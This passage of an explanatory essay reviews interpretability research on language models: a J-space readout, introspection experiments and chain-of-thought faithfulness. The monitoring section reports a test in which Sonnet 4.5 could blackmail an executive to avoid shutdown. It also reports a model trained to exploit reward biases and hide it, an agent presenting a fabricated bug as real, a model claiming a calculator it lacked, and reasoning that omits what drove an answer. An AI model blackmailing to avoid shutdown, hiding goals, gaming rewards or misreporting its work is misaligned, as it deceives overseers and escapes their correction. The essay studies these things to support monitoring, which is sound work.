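Information can also guide the model without appearing in J-space. To continue text with lines of a fixed width, the model has to track how many characters each line contains. No numbers appeared in the readout during this task, and a swap that turned counts in the forties into counts in the sixties did not move the line breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. The people in Fourneret and Jeannerod's line-drawing experiment, by contrast, could not report their corrections accurately even when asked.

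For a broader test, the researchers suppressed J-space by removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token position across a band of layers. They left in place the vectors for words the model was about to say, to test its reasoning and not its ability to speak. Most of its predictions of ordinary text changed little, and it did about as well as before at multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and grammar, and finding answers in a passage. But the heaviest suppression cut its accuracy on two-step questions to almost zero. The model also did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at ciphers, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and open trivia questions.

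The experiment removed ten vectors at each position, so Anthropic oversimplifies when it describes this as deleting J-space entirely. It also oversimplifies when it lists the recall of simple facts among the abilities that don't need J-space, because the model did worse on trivia when it had to produce the answer itself. J-space may matter more for generating an answer than for choosing or extracting one.

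Suppressing J-space hurt the model's performance on mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold the intermediate results instead. Suppression also made the model's descriptions of its own experience flatter and more mechanical, but it had the same effect on descriptions of a stranger opening a letter. J-space thus seems to support vivid language about experience in general, so this result gives no particular reason to treat the model's vivid descriptions of its own experience as accurate.

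### Where J-space operates and how much it holds

J-space behaves like a workspace from about layer 38 to layer 92, on a scale where 0 is the first layer and 100 the last. Readouts from earlier layers are mostly noise, and those from later layers mainly show the next token. Within this band, the readouts can show a calculation step by step. When Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top entry in the readout was first 21, then 42, then 49.

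The researchers checked the lower boundary without the lens. They fed the model artificial blends of two country names and measured which country the activations resembled more. In early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the blend, but from about layer 38 they settled on one country or the other. Something changes at that depth, although the early layers could still contain reportable concepts that the lens can't read.

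At any position within the band, about 25 J-lens vectors are typically active. J-space holds fewer separate ideas than that, because several words can describe one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the readout across all layers, and only one or two in any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout by the time it had read the first few, so J-space apparently held the category rather than a memory of the list.

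In the middle layers, the next layer's weights also amplify J-lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions. This fits the idea of a store that many processes read.

### Comparisons with the brain and with an open model

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop the version of workspace theory that describes how neurons might implement it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they call the discovery of J-space a landmark. They find good evidence that Claude makes information available throughout its system, but only preliminary signs that it monitors its own states, which they treat as a separate ability.

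One such sign is that "damn" appeared in the readout in 82 percent of trials in which the model was told not to think about something, and in none of the trials in which it was told to think about it. But Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction itself may have produced the word, rather than the model's failure to follow it.

The commentary is not a fully independent review. The commentators discussed drafts with Anthropic, which ran new experiments partly in response, and Dehaene used Claude to help write the first draft. One of the new experiments strengthens the case. The researchers gave the model 63 descriptions that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants and the Louvre. After they removed "France" from the early part of the J-space band, the model could still name the country, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when told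 to name a different one. The early representation seems to help the model hold back an obvious answer.

Dehaene and Naccache also point to large differences from the brain:

- Human working memory typically holds three or four items, and doing two things at once usually causes marked interference. Claude's interference was milder. Asking it to hold a concept while doing arithmetic reduced how often the correct result appeared in J-space from 95 to 72 percent.
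- The theory predicts neurons specialised for the workspace, whereas J-space shares its units with everything else the model computes.
- Brain activity can circulate and keep a thought going, whereas a forward pass runs through the layers only once.

Researchers can also try the J-lens on models outside Anthropic, because Anthropic released the code and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia fitted lenses for dozens of open models. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies one to Google's Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model with 34 layers. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24, and "legs" and "claws" followed in layer 25. The logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This reproduces the readout for a single prompt, and without edits to Gemma's activations, it does not show whether Gemma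 used the concept to reach an answer.

### Reading what the model leaves unsaid

A monitor with access to a model's activations can use the J-lens to find concepts that the model never writes down. In a test scenario where Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in J-space before the model had written anything. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the vectors for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs and called the scenario a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent. Its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, which a monitor judging only its actions would have missed.

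The researchers also examined a model that another group had trained to exploit biases in the program scoring its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its readout even on unrelated prompts. Neither word appeared when the researchers applied the logit lens to the same activations, or in the readout of a comparison model without the hidden goal. But the researchers knew which goal to look for. A monitor checking an unfamiliar model would have to decide which words in a long ranked list were suspicious.

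Individual words can also be hard to interpret. In the blackmail test, "fake" meant that the model had recognised a staged situation, but in another audit it appeared as a model prepared to invent a software bug and report it as real. The readout lists active concepts without showing how they relate, so a monitor needs the surrounding text to tell suspicion from deceit. The lens also outputs only single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as "black", and a plan whose main idea has no single-token name may not show up clearly. An extension that handles longer words had a similar success rate on concepts of one to four tokens, but it sometimes skipped to the answer. Some readouts make no sense, and the researchers have not measured how often this happens.

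Developers can change J-space through training. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on its principles whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a bug and had to report its progress. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the ethics-related vectors that the training had strengthened raised it to 0.22. Training the model on what to say when asked to reflect had therefore changed its behaviour even when no one asked. The experiment did not test whether training could also make the readout look more ethical without improving the behaviour. If it could, the J-lens would be less useful to a monitor.

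Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that monitoring J-space is enough to catch misbehaviour. If training reinforces a harmful behaviour until it is as routine as breaking lines at the right width, the model could carry it out with nothing relevant in J-space. A monitor would then find no warning there, and the model might be unable to report the cause if asked.

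## Does a language model have access to its own states that an outside observer lacks?

A language model that describes itself correctly may be drawing on its internal states or making a guess that any well-informed outsider would make. Nisbett and Wilson drew the same distinction for people. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a test of introspection in models: privileged access and second-order computation.

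Privileged access means that a model's report depends on its internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. If a model is given a text about a funeral and reports a sombre state, the report fails this condition, because anyone who read the same text could have guessed it. The privilege is relative to what the observer can see. Someone with the network's weights and input could recompute its activations, but the outsider in these tests is usually a person or program that sees only the text or the model's past behaviour.

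A model's report involves second-order computation if it comes from a representation about another representation, such as "my answer was a guess". Using activations is not enough, since everything a network does uses them. A model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative reads out its own activations, but we wouldn't call that introspection.

To show that a system can meet one of the two conditions without the other, Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of the activations, ‖h‖, exceeds a threshold τ. Suppose ‖h‖ normally stays below 100 and a researcher's tampering raises it to 130. With τ at 110, the rule would be right every time, and nobody who saw only the text could match it. The rule would have privileged access, but it would only compare a number with a threshold, without representing the fact that something had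 altered its state.

Such a rule might work well as a tampering alarm, but it would miss any tampering that left the size unchanged, and it could not identify what had changed. A monitor that relied on a model's self-reports would therefore need information about how the model produces them, as well as how often they are right.

### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested privileged access by asking models to predict their own behaviour. In one example, a model completed the phrase "Early in 1931, the" with "Kingdom of Nejd". In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its output would be if it received that prompt. The right answer was "i". They did not let the model write out any working, so it could not write the completion first and then read off the second character.

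Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as if they had always given the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new sets of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent.

To test whether a model uses inside knowledge to predict its own behaviour, researchers trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although both had trained on the same number and mix of examples. In another test, the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training. The model's predictions changed to match, even though that training included no descriptions of the new behaviour.

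Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by self-simulation, working out its answer internally and then extracting the second character. Singh and colleagues point out that this would be privileged access without second-order computation. Self-simulation would also explain why the models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, which they could not easily work out before answering. A monitor could get the same information more reliably by running the model on the prompt.

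Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a different objection, that Llama may predict itself better than GPT-4o can simply because the two models differ in many ways. A fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point.

Song and colleagues compared 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, like "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". They measured each model's actual preference as

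ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂),

where P(S₁) is the probability that the model gives to the first sentence. If it is ten times as likely to write the first sentence as the second, ΔDirect is about 2.3. They also asked the model which sentence was better and calculated a stated preference, ΔMeta, from the probabilities of its two possible replies.

If a model has privileged access to its own states, its stated preferences should match its actual preferences better than they match those of a nearly identical model. Song and colleagues found no such advantage in experiments on grammar or next-word prediction. The models' stated and actual preferences were both usually correct on grammar, so the models could interpret the question correctly. But the two agreed only modestly, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

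*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) stresses that Song and colleagues' conclusion rests on null results. A model and its near-twin may be so similar that any advantage the model has in predicting itself is too small to detect. Or the models may answer questions about grammar from factual knowledge but write sentences using different knowledge. They would then lack introspective access to the knowledge behind their writing, but the result would be weak evidence about their access to other states. Song and colleagues also did not train the models to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues' models needed that training.

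### Reporting preferences that training put there

Dillon Plunkett and colleagues devised a test in 2025 that makes the correct answer hard to guess. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, describe and extend it. The researchers invent a customer, such as Gregor Samsa shopping for washing machines, and randomly choose how much weight he gives to each of five attributes, such as noise and price. Each machine's value to him is the weighted sum of its scores on those attributes, as in the model that Morris and colleagues fitted to people's choices of homes. The researchers train a language model to choose as Samsa would, without showing it his weights, and then ask it for the weights in a new conversation. The model cannot work them out from common sense, because they are random, and it cannot look back at its earlier choices, because the conversation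 is new.

Atkinson and colleagues trained Alibaba's Qwen3 models on 100 such customers. Partway through training, the preferences behind the 32-billion-parameter model's choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the preferences it was using. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller models learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately, and the reports of two of them tended to contradict their choices.

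These results support privileged access, because an outsider who saw only the question could not produce accurate reports. But the model could produce them without observing itself choose. Singh and colleagues note that Plunkett's team acknowledged a simpler possibility, that training stores the preference as self-knowledge and the model later recites it. A recited preference could become false if later training changed the model's choices but not the stored record.

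Atkinson and colleagues looked inside the models for signs of such a split. For 32 matched pairs of accurate and inaccurate reporters, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two patterns was 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones, where 1 means identical. Accurate reporters apparently use more of the same weights for both tasks. This overlap doesn't show second-order computation, but a monitor might be able to use it to judge whether to trust a report without checking the report's content. So far the method has worked only on models trained for this one kind of choice.

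### Injecting a concept

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, took a more direct approach with Claude models. Instead of looking for a state the model already had, he put one there and asked whether the model noticed. The method, concept injection, works like this:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record its activations at one layer, just before it replies.
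2. Subtract its average activations for the same request about other words. The difference, v, represents "bread".
3. In a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject thoughts into the model's network and does so in half the trials. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
4. While the model processes the question and answers it, add the vector to its activations at that layer: h_new = h + αv, where α sets the strength.
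5. Run control trials with the same text and no injection.

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, reported an injection before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, succeeding in about 20 percent of trials at the best injection strength and a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. The standard Claude models reported no injections in 100 control trials.

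Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection before the concept had appeared in its reply, so the information must have travelled through its activations. If a model instead writes "bread" several times and then says that it must be thinking about bread, it could have learned this by reading its own output. To check whether injections just made the model say yes, Lindsey also asked it unrelated questions whose answer was no. Injections did not increase its rate of yes answers to these questions.

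Most trials still failed. In one, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injections, the model showed any sign of noticing the concept in just 2 of 50 trials. He also warns that the model may invent the details it adds, such as how an injected thought feels.

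In a related experiment, Lindsey forced the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply where it made no sense, and the model afterward called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" vector into the model's activations before the forced word, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations and not only on the transcript, unlike the answers of the people who defended a photograph they had never chosen. But anyone who can alter those activations can also change the model's account of what it meant to do.

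### An alarm that mostly says "apple"

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. The ranges below cover injections at different layers and include only coherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported an injection | 3.6–53.9% | 4.3–31.7% |
| Named the right concept | 1.3–13.9% | 0.7–12.9% |
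| False alarms in control trials | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

There were no false alarms, but there were too few control trials to show that the false-alarm rate is close to zero. If the true rate were nearly 10 percent for Qwen and 6 percent for Llama, each would still have about a one in twenty chance of producing none.

When the models misidentified the injected concept, they guessed common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever the concept was. "Apple" was the most frequent wrong guess for both models, and made up most of the wrong guesses for Qwen but not for the other model. If the models had partial access to the concept, their mistakes should tend to be related to it, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without identifying it.

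Two experiments on Qwen support this. When the researchers stopped the injection just before the reply began, Qwen reported injections about as often as before but, for injections in the later layers, mentioned the right concept much less often. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at one layer. When the model names the right concept, the continuing injection may simply have pushed its wording toward that concept.

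Some of the reports of injection may not be real detections either. At many layers, an injected Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. The researchers therefore looked for layers where reports about another model were much less common. Even there, in 29 percent of trials at one setting, it claimed to feel as though it had hands, and in 16.3 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than this, so a readiness to agree doesn't fully explain those reports.

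### Classifiers that see only the text, and a prompt that imitates an injection

Singh and colleagues found that a model doesn't need access to its own states to do well on some other tests of introspection. In one, a model sees sentences labelled according to its own activations and has to predict the labels of new sentences. The sentences describe acts such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", and some of the labels came from a probe for ethical violations. A model could therefore do well by noticing which sentences described bad behaviour.

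Singh and colleagues removed this clue by shuffling the ethical labels before training the probe. The new labels still reflected the model's activations but no longer matched anything obvious in the text. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label. In another version of the test, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the numbers that represent the input words before the network processes them, and these classifiers matched or beat the model.

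A similar result came from a test in which models predict how strongly they hold a fact, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicts it. Llama 3 70B had scored 46 percent on one version with three possible answers. A classifier that saw only the names involved, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50 percent, though it could learn from up to 450 examples while the model had 30. A model therefore doesn't need privileged access to score this well, but Llama may still have had some.

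This objection does not apply to concept injection, because the text is the same with and without the injection. Singh and colleagues accept that the experiment tests privileged access, but question what the model is reporting. They added a condition in which they left the activations alone and instead told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept.

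Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern when injection trials were compared only with normal trials. But they also often reported the obsessive prompt as an injection. When Singh and colleagues added "the prompt was manipulated" as an option, Llama still favoured "injection" and did little better than chance, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also failed to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

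The obsessive prompt presumably does put a model in an unusual state, so the reports have some basis, but they can't be used to tell tampering from strange text. This is a practical problem for a monitor because deployed models receive plenty of strange text. A monitor with no false positives on ordinary control prompts could have a much higher rate in use. Singh and colleagues did not test Claude, and they expect that training could teach a model to separate the two cases.

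### How a model notices the change

Researchers can examine a network's internal computation to see whether detection is more than a general tendency to say yes. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, did this with Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). They used a tool that breaks a layer's computation into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular pattern.

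The researchers found that the model denies an injection by default, and that a group of "gate" features maintains this denial. An injection activates many weak "evidence carrier" features in earlier layers. Together these reduce the gates' activity, which allows the model to report the injection. When the researchers reset the gates to their values from a run without injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they put gate values from an injected run into a normal one, the model falsely reported an injection in up to 25.1 percent of trials.

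Naming the concept depended mostly on other, later parts of the network. This fits Lederman and Mahowald's finding that models can detect an injection without identifying the injected concept.

The circuit also does more than respond to a push towards "yes". In 23.3 percent of pairs of easily detected concepts, adding concept A and subtracting concept B triggered it, and so did adding B and subtracting A. If it responded to a single direction in the activations, at most one of these could trigger it. But the circuit adds up signs of disturbance until they override a default "no", which is much like Singh and colleagues' threshold rule. Macar and colleagues have shown that detection has a specific mechanism, but not that the mechanism represents the state as the model's own.

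Training strongly affects whether the model uses this mechanism to answer. Before it was trained as an assistant, Gemma reported injections in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo, an open model with public versions from each stage of training, false alarms fell almost to zero only after the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

Training can also make a model too reluctant to report, so its denial of an injection is weak evidence that none occurred. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that produces refusals, its detection rate at one injection strength rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, and its false alarm rate rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. In trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that activations in the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly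 as in control trials, before later layers suppressed the signal.

### Whether something changed, and where

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, designed a task that makes a general bias toward answering "yes" less useful. They label ten words in a prompt, add a concept vector to the activations at one of them or at none, and ask the model for the affected label or "none". The text never changes, and the researchers score only the first token of the answer.

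The researchers tested small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Across six ways of labelling the words, the models averaged between 44 and 66 percent correct when there was an injection, compared with 10 percent for guessing a position at random. The researchers had first selected the 300 concepts that each model located best, so other concepts would probably produce lower scores. When there was no injection, the models correctly answered "none" in 63 to 89 percent of trials on average, but Llama did so in only 13 percent when the labels were digits in shuffled order.

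The team then looked for the attention heads responsible, which carry information from one token position to another. A group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers affected whether the model reported any change, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected the router heads to a different word, the model most often named that word. Resetting the gate heads to the values they had without an injection suppressed the report, even when the router heads still carried the location.

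Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no single attention head or attention layer that was critical for detection. The tasks may explain the difference. Zou and colleagues alter one earlier word, so attention has to carry the information to where the model answers. In Lindsey's procedure, the injection continues while the model answers, so the model may not need attention to detect it.

Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. In their view, a report of an internally caused change is introspective if it depends on the change, is produced by an internal route and is not just a direct translation of the changed state into words. By that standard, their models have some introspective access. Whether the models also meet Singh and colleagues' stricter condition depends on whether the gate heads represent the change as a change or merely react to it.

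In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) show that locating a change in a model's activations may be easier than it sounds. They altered the activations for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B and trained a simple probe to identify that sentence from the activations at the end of the prompt. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98.3 percent of the time, while the model's answers were at chance. By the end of pretraining, the probe was right 99.1 percent of the time and the model 89.6 percent.

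The probe worked even on an untrained network with random weights, scoring 37.2 percent where chance was about 11 percent. A strong alteration evidently leaves a trace that the network's basic wiring carries forward, and training then teaches the model to report it. The trained model's accuracy also fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers made the alteration a few layers later. Success at this task is still a form of privileged access, but it gives little reason to expect a model can report something less conspicuous, such as why it refused a loan.

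### States that nobody injected

A monitor usually needs to detect states that arise in normal use. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, compared such states with models' own ratings of them. They trained probes for four states, including happiness and focus, in eight models and followed each model through 100 conversations. After each reply, they asked the model to rate one of the states from 0 to 9.

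The ratings hardly reflected the model's state before the question. Where ratings and probe readings were correlated, the reading from before the question explained an average of 2 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6 percent for a reading taken as the model began its answer. Asking the question changed the reading substantially, and asking about the length of the last reply changed it just as much.

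Pushing the activations along a probe's direction changed the model's rating as expected in 25 of 32 cases. But the rating was more closely linked to its own probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. The models were using information about their internal states without distinguishing those states from one another. Someone who can run the probe would do better to read it before asking the model for a rating than to rely on the rating.

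Training might improve such reports if researchers can check the answers. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) asked models questions about their internal workings that have definite answers. Many large models send each token through only a few of the sub-networks, called experts, in a layer. One question was which expert layer 17 had ranked highest for the word "cat". One Qwen model has 256 experts per layer, so a random guess would be right once in 256 tries. Geiping reports that models learned to answer such questions without losing other abilities.

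A high score here would not by itself prove privileged access. If "cat" nearly always went to the same expert, an outsider with enough examples could learn that too. Geiping therefore requires the report to change when the internal state changes, even if the visible text stays the same.

Whoever runs the model can log its choice of experts directly, so this training would help a monitor most if it also improved the model's reports on states that nobody can check. Binder and colleagues tested for that kind of transfer in 2024. Their models learned to predict simple features of their own answers but did not improve at related tasks that required self-awareness.

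## Do a model's stated reasons match how it reached its answer?

Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Anthropic's researchers traced how it does this by breaking its computation into features, as Macar and colleagues later did with Gemma, and mapping which features drive which others. Their 2025 paper on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the company's interpretability site, describes two paths that run in parallel:

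- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates a feature for "the sum is near 92".
- The other path works out the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

The number ending in 5 that lies closest to 92 is 95, so the two paths together settle the answer.

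When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its reply was that it had added the ones to make 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The reply was correct about 6 and 9 making a number ending in 5, but the tracing showed that the model had used an estimate instead of carrying.

The evidence for the last-digit path is good because the researchers could edit that path. The same feature is active when the model works out the year of an academic journal's 36th volume by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The evidence that the model never carries is weaker because, as Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) acknowledges, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts.

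The researchers think the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, while training directly shaped how it adds. Its explanation is therefore a standard account of how people add, like the standard reasons Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave for choosing stockings.

### Reasons written before the answer

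The model described carrying the 1 only after it had answered, so the description could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can be part of the computation, but it may also be a rationalization for an answer the model would have given anyway.

Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku's stated reasoning matched its internal computation in some cases but not others. When the model had to find the square root of 0.64, its written reasoning included taking the square root of 64, and the researchers' tracing showed that it used this step. When they asked it to multiply the cosine of 23423 by 5, it could not work out the answer directly. In one run, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have, and the tracing showed no sign of a calculation.

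In another run, the user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, the value needed to make the final answer 4. Suppressing the features for "4" or "divide by 5" moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested a different answer, the model's reasoning ended at that answer. But when they made the same change to the square-root problem, the model always worked out that the square root of 64 is 8 and reached the correct answer, 0.8.

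Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, call an explanation faithful if it identifies the causes that mattered to an output and correctly describes how they led to it. They set four conditions for a chain of thought:

- causal relevance: changing a written step would change the conclusion;
- causal dependence: the conclusion depends on the written reasoning and not on some ulterior factor;
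- completeness: the chain includes every critical cause;
- soundness: the steps follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic.

They relax the last condition, since a model may reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. The cosine chain fails on completeness because it leaves out the suggested answer. A chain can also fail on relevance. Suppose a model calculates the longest side of a right triangle as 16, when it should be 13, but uses 13 to calculate the perimeter a few lines later. Following its written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model must have found the right length some other way.

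### Planting a hint

Circuit tracing takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of a few dozen words, which is too slow to measure an error rate. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues instead added a known influence to the prompt and looked for any mention of it in the chain of thought. They gave models worked examples in which the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on new questions. According to Barez and colleagues, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent, and the chains of thought contained detailed justifications for the wrong answers but no mention of the pattern.

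Later experiments used explicit hints. To decide whether a hint has influenced a model, researchers compare its answers with and without the hint:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C".
3. If the answer changes to C, count the hint as used. Leave out all other cases.
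4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

This test doesn't require asking the model whether it used the hint. But an unsure model might switch answers because of any extra text, and with three other options, a random switch would land on the hinted one a third of the time. The test also cannot detect the use of a hint that matches the answer the model would have given without it.

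In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied such a test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Barez and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

Other researchers got much higher figures for DeepSeek-R1. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 mentioned hints 59 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports 74.8 percent for R1. It attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to its more explicit hints, its broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model.

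DeepSeek-R1 therefore has no single rate of mentioning what influenced its answers. Comparing R1 with V3 is more informative because Chua and Evans gave both models the same test, and the results suggest that reasoning models are more likely to mention hints. Even at 74.8 percent, about one in four affected answers came with a chain of thought that gave no sign of what had changed the answer.

### Can a chain be faithful without naming the hint?

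Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a network does many things at once and any account in ordinary sentences has to leave some out. They ran the hint test on three small models and found that the chains for at least 80 percent of the affected answers did not mention the hint. They then applied other measures to those chains.

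The simplest test is to replace the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the chain was contributing to it. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the chains that had failed the hint test passed this one. The highest figure was 60 percent, or 72 percent among two larger models.

Researchers have also trained a model to forget one step of its written chain of reasoning, then checked whether its answer changes when it answers without writing a chain. At least half of the Llama 3.2 3B chains they could test this way passed. The test is lenient because a chain passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer.

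Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 chains for each question to see whether the hint would eventually appear. They measured the chance that at least one of k chains mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where n is the number of chains that reach the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor hint and k = 16, Google's Gemma 3 4B scored close to 0.9, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the prompt's formatting code or marked with black squares, generating more chains made little difference for any of the three.

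A high score on this measure would not help a monitor much. Suppose all 128 chains reach the hinted answer and 16 of them mention the hint. Any one chain has a 12.5 percent chance of mentioning it, yet faithful@16 is about 0.9. The model can mention the hint, but a monitor normally reads only the chain that came with the action.

Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence comes from mixing prompts and chains. Let p(x, c) be the probability of the hinted answer given prompt x and chain c, and let x_h and c_h be the versions with the hint. Then

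direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer a probability of 10 percent with the original prompt and chain. If we add the hint to the prompt but keep the original chain, the probability rises to 30 percent, a direct effect of 20 percentage points. If we instead keep the original prompt but supply the chain the model wrote after seeing the hint, the probability rises from 10 to 45 percent, an indirect effect of 35 points. In this example, the hint acts mostly through the written steps.

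With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains did not mention the hint. The direct effect was usually larger for hints in the formatting code, while the indirect effect was usually larger for black squares. These chains therefore helped determine the answers rather than only justifying answers already reached.

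But a chain of thought that reflects a hint's influence without mentioning the hint can still mislead a reader. Claude 3.5 Haiku's statement that the cosine was 0.8 may well have helped produce the answer 4, but a reader could not tell where 0.8 came from. If a monitor is meant to check whether a model relied on the intended considerations, omitting the consideration that changed the answer is a serious fault, whether we call it unfaithfulness or incompleteness. Barez and colleagues make completeness a condition of faithfulness, so part of their disagreement with Zaman and Srivastava is about what "faithfulness" means.

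Zaman and Srivastava's method of detecting mentions of the hint was also unreliable. They had a language model judge each chain. Only 36 percent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 percent of the real ones. It still agreed with human labels 80 percent of the time, which is possible because most chains did not mention the hint. Their conclusions did not change when they repeated the dots and forgetting tests on chains that contained none of the hint's wording.

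| Measure | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning a planted hint | The chain names one known influence | Whether the other steps mattered |
| Replacing the chain with dots | The answer depended on the chain | Whether the chain names the real causes |
| Forgetting one step | The content of that step matters to the answer | Whether the other steps do |
| Generating many chains | The model can mention the hint | Whether the chain a monitor reads will |
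| Mixing prompts and chains | The hint acted partly through the chain | Whether a reader could detect the hint |
| Tracing circuits | Some internal steps match the text | What happens in the untraced computation |

Tests that delete steps from a model's chain of thought are also hard to interpret. A model may have several routes to an answer. If researchers delete "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain about the square root of 144, the model may still answer 12 from memory, even if it used that step in the original run. Barez and colleagues also warn that an edited chain may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves unpredictably. The answer could then change even if the deleted step had never mattered.

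### When the reasoning has to steer a car

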